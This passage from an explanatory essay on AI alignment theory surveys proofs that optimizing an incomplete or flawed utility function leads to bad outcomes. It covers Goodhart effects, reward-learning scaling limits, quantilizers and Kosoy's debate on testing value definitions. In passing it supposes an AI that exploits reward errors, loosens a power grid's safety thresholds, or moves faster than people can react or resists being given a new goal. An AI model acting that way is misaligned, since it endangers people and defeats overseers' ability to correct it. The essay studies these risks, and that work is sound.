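C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact for every u. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low minimum. For any level of utility, however terrible, there is then a minimum low enough that optimization eventually takes people below that level. This holds for every incomplete function that increases with the attributes it counts.

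The video site meets the compactness condition because each extra unit of revenue reduces well-being by more than the last. If each unit always reduced it by half a point, the total would keep rising with revenue, and omitting well-being would be harmless. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every incomplete goal leads to disaster. But diminishing returns are common, and some things people care about can get very bad.

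Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. One is to forbid the AI to change the omitted attributes. On the video site, this would prevent it from acting at all, since it can't raise revenue without lowering well-being. The other is to let people replace the function as conditions change. Counting only revenue is safe until revenue reaches 4, when the loss from another unit would equal the gain, and people should then stop the AI or give it a new function. For this to work, they have to recognize that point, and the AI must not waste resources, move faster than people can react or resist the change.

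Including every attribute people care about wouldn't be enough either, because the function could still trade them off at the wrong rates. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant AI that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It may still spend its whole budget on the cheapest ingredients and serve as many terrible meals as possible.

They prove that a function of this kind can guarantee an outcome at or below a given level of human value exactly when some efficient outcome, meaning one where no attribute can rise unless another falls, is that bad. The AI won't waste anything, but it may choose an extreme that people would never have chosen. This is the earlier problem of weights, so a proof that U contains every human value would also have to cover the exchange rates between those values.

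### How much optimization a flawed goal can bear

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information a safe goal must contain. They define a catastrophe as a result worse than some level between what random behaviour would achieve and what an AI would achieve by competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. Random behaviour is mostly harmless, because doing serious damage takes skill. Their theorem is that a goal safe for a very capable AI must contain at least

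D / p

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over the environments the AI might be in, with which the AI could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures how much better safe performance is than the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. The reason for dividing by p is that the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the goal has to contain enough safe alternatives.

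If safe performance is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal leads to about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the goal needs at least 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues think the actual requirement is vastly larger. For an AI that maintains software, a single outcome includes everything it will ever observe, which might take terabytes to describe, and a plan for all contingencies might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem doesn't establish those figures, and nobody has measured them.

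The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. In practice it does, since anyone who dislikes a burnt kitchen will probably dislike a burnt office. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement could still be enormous. But both versions assume that the outcomes the AI can reach contain no information about what people want. The bound therefore doesn't rule out short indirect definitions, which get their information from people in the AI's world.

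Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result about weaker optimization, called Goldilocks' Law. However few bits a goal contains, some goal of that size improves on the starting point if the AI pursues it gently enough, staying close to a harmless default that leaves some room for improvement. For example, an AI that maintains a power grid's software and tries to minimize outages might begin by fixing ordinary bugs. If it optimized harder, it might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns.

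How hard to push depends on how much people have told the AI. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study systems that learn a reward from M comparisons between pairs of responses. K measures how far training moves the system from its original behaviour. In their model, the improvement by people's own standards is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

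where σ is the spread in the quality of responses and p is now the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given request. Because of the square root and the logarithm, more data helps very slowly. Doubling the improvement available from 1,000 comparisons would take roughly a trillion. The formula also implies that K should grow only as fast as log(pM), since optimizing further can't add to the guaranteed gain and may exploit errors in the learned reward.

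Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. A large language model was used in place of people, so the experiment measured how well smaller models learned the larger model's preferences. The theory also assumes that response quality follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare.

That assumption matters because extreme errors make optimization dangerous. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) takes its title from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If large errors in the measure are rare compared with large differences in real quality, the highest scores mostly go to good options. As large errors become more common, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. Suppose one café rating in 10,000 contains a typing error that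 adds 1,000 points. Someone who picks the highest-rated of ten cafés will probably get a good one, but the highest-rated of a million almost certainly has a typing error in its rating.

Cross and colleagues suggest AI designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the best. In the railway with 20 switches, a maximizer is certain to cause the crash, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent of settings has about one chance in 10,000 of causing it. But the quantilizer gives up some of the value that maximizing a correct function would produce, and its risk grows with repeated choices.

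### Whether a wrong utility function would reveal itself

Kosoy and a critic debated a related problem in an online exchange about value loading, which means giving an AI the right values. Kosoy planned to define what it means for a physical agent to have a value system, and then specify a procedure that takes a person and returns that person's value system. The critic objected, as mentioned earlier, that researchers would get no feedback showing that the procedure was wrong, so they would have to get the theory of human thought right on the first attempt.

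Kosoy replied that thousands of brilliant researchers, working for generations, would probably come to understand friendly aliens with their own values and biases, and could then do the same with another species. Kosoy compared this to discovering physical laws, a process the universal prior describes mathematically. The comparison makes it plausible that people could learn a lot about the aliens, but it doesn't answer the objection. Two theories of the aliens' values can predict exactly the same behaviour, so a wrong one may never make a wrong prediction the way a wrong physical theory eventually does.

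Kosoy agreed that testing is very hard, but proposed a partial solution. Researchers could describe two simple scenarios formally, ask a superintelligent mathematical oracle which one the utility function scores higher, and compare the result with their own judgement. The oracle was hypothetical, but AI systems that write machine-checked proofs could now do part of this work. Kosoy admitted that complex scenarios couldn't be tested this way, which leaves a lot of room for the function to go wrong. But Kosoy thought success on simple scenarios would be much stronger evidence for a function that people had principled reasons to believe in than for an AI built by trial and error.

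An example Kosoy gave elsewhere in the exchange could serve as one of these scenarios. A patient wants whichever pill works, but starts out 90 percent confident in homeopathy and often has no time to think, so the patient usually takes the homeopathic pill. A good procedure should still conclude, from the cases in which the patient had time to reason, that the patient prefers the pill that works. There are only eight possible outcomes, so researchers can work out the answer by hand and see that a procedure that returned "prefers homeopathy" was wrong.

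A counting argument supports Kosoy's view that such checks are more informative for short definitions. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ definitions of exactly 1,000 bits. If each wrong one has an even chance of failing each check, independently of the other checks, the probability that any wrong definition passes 1,020 checks is less than one in a million. A neural network with billions of adjustable numbers would need billions of checks for the same guarantee. A short definition is also less likely to be wrong at just one setting of the railway switches. Its mistakes are more likely to follow a pattern, such as a reversed sign, that shows up in simple cases.

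The argument fails for mistakes that occur only in complicated cases, because a definition with such a mistake passes every simple check. For example, a scenario with two pills contains no simulators trying to manipulate the universal prior, no backup copy of Ana's question file and no deliberators who have spent a century with an unlimited computer. The checks also require someone to know the right answer and write the scenario in the formal language. This is feasible for a patient with two pills but not yet for torture or friendship.

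Researchers could look for hidden errors more directly by asking the oracle which outcome the function ranks highest. In the railway example, this would reveal the crash without testing a million settings. For a utility function over the whole world, the answer would describe an entire future, and people would have to judge whether they wanted that future.
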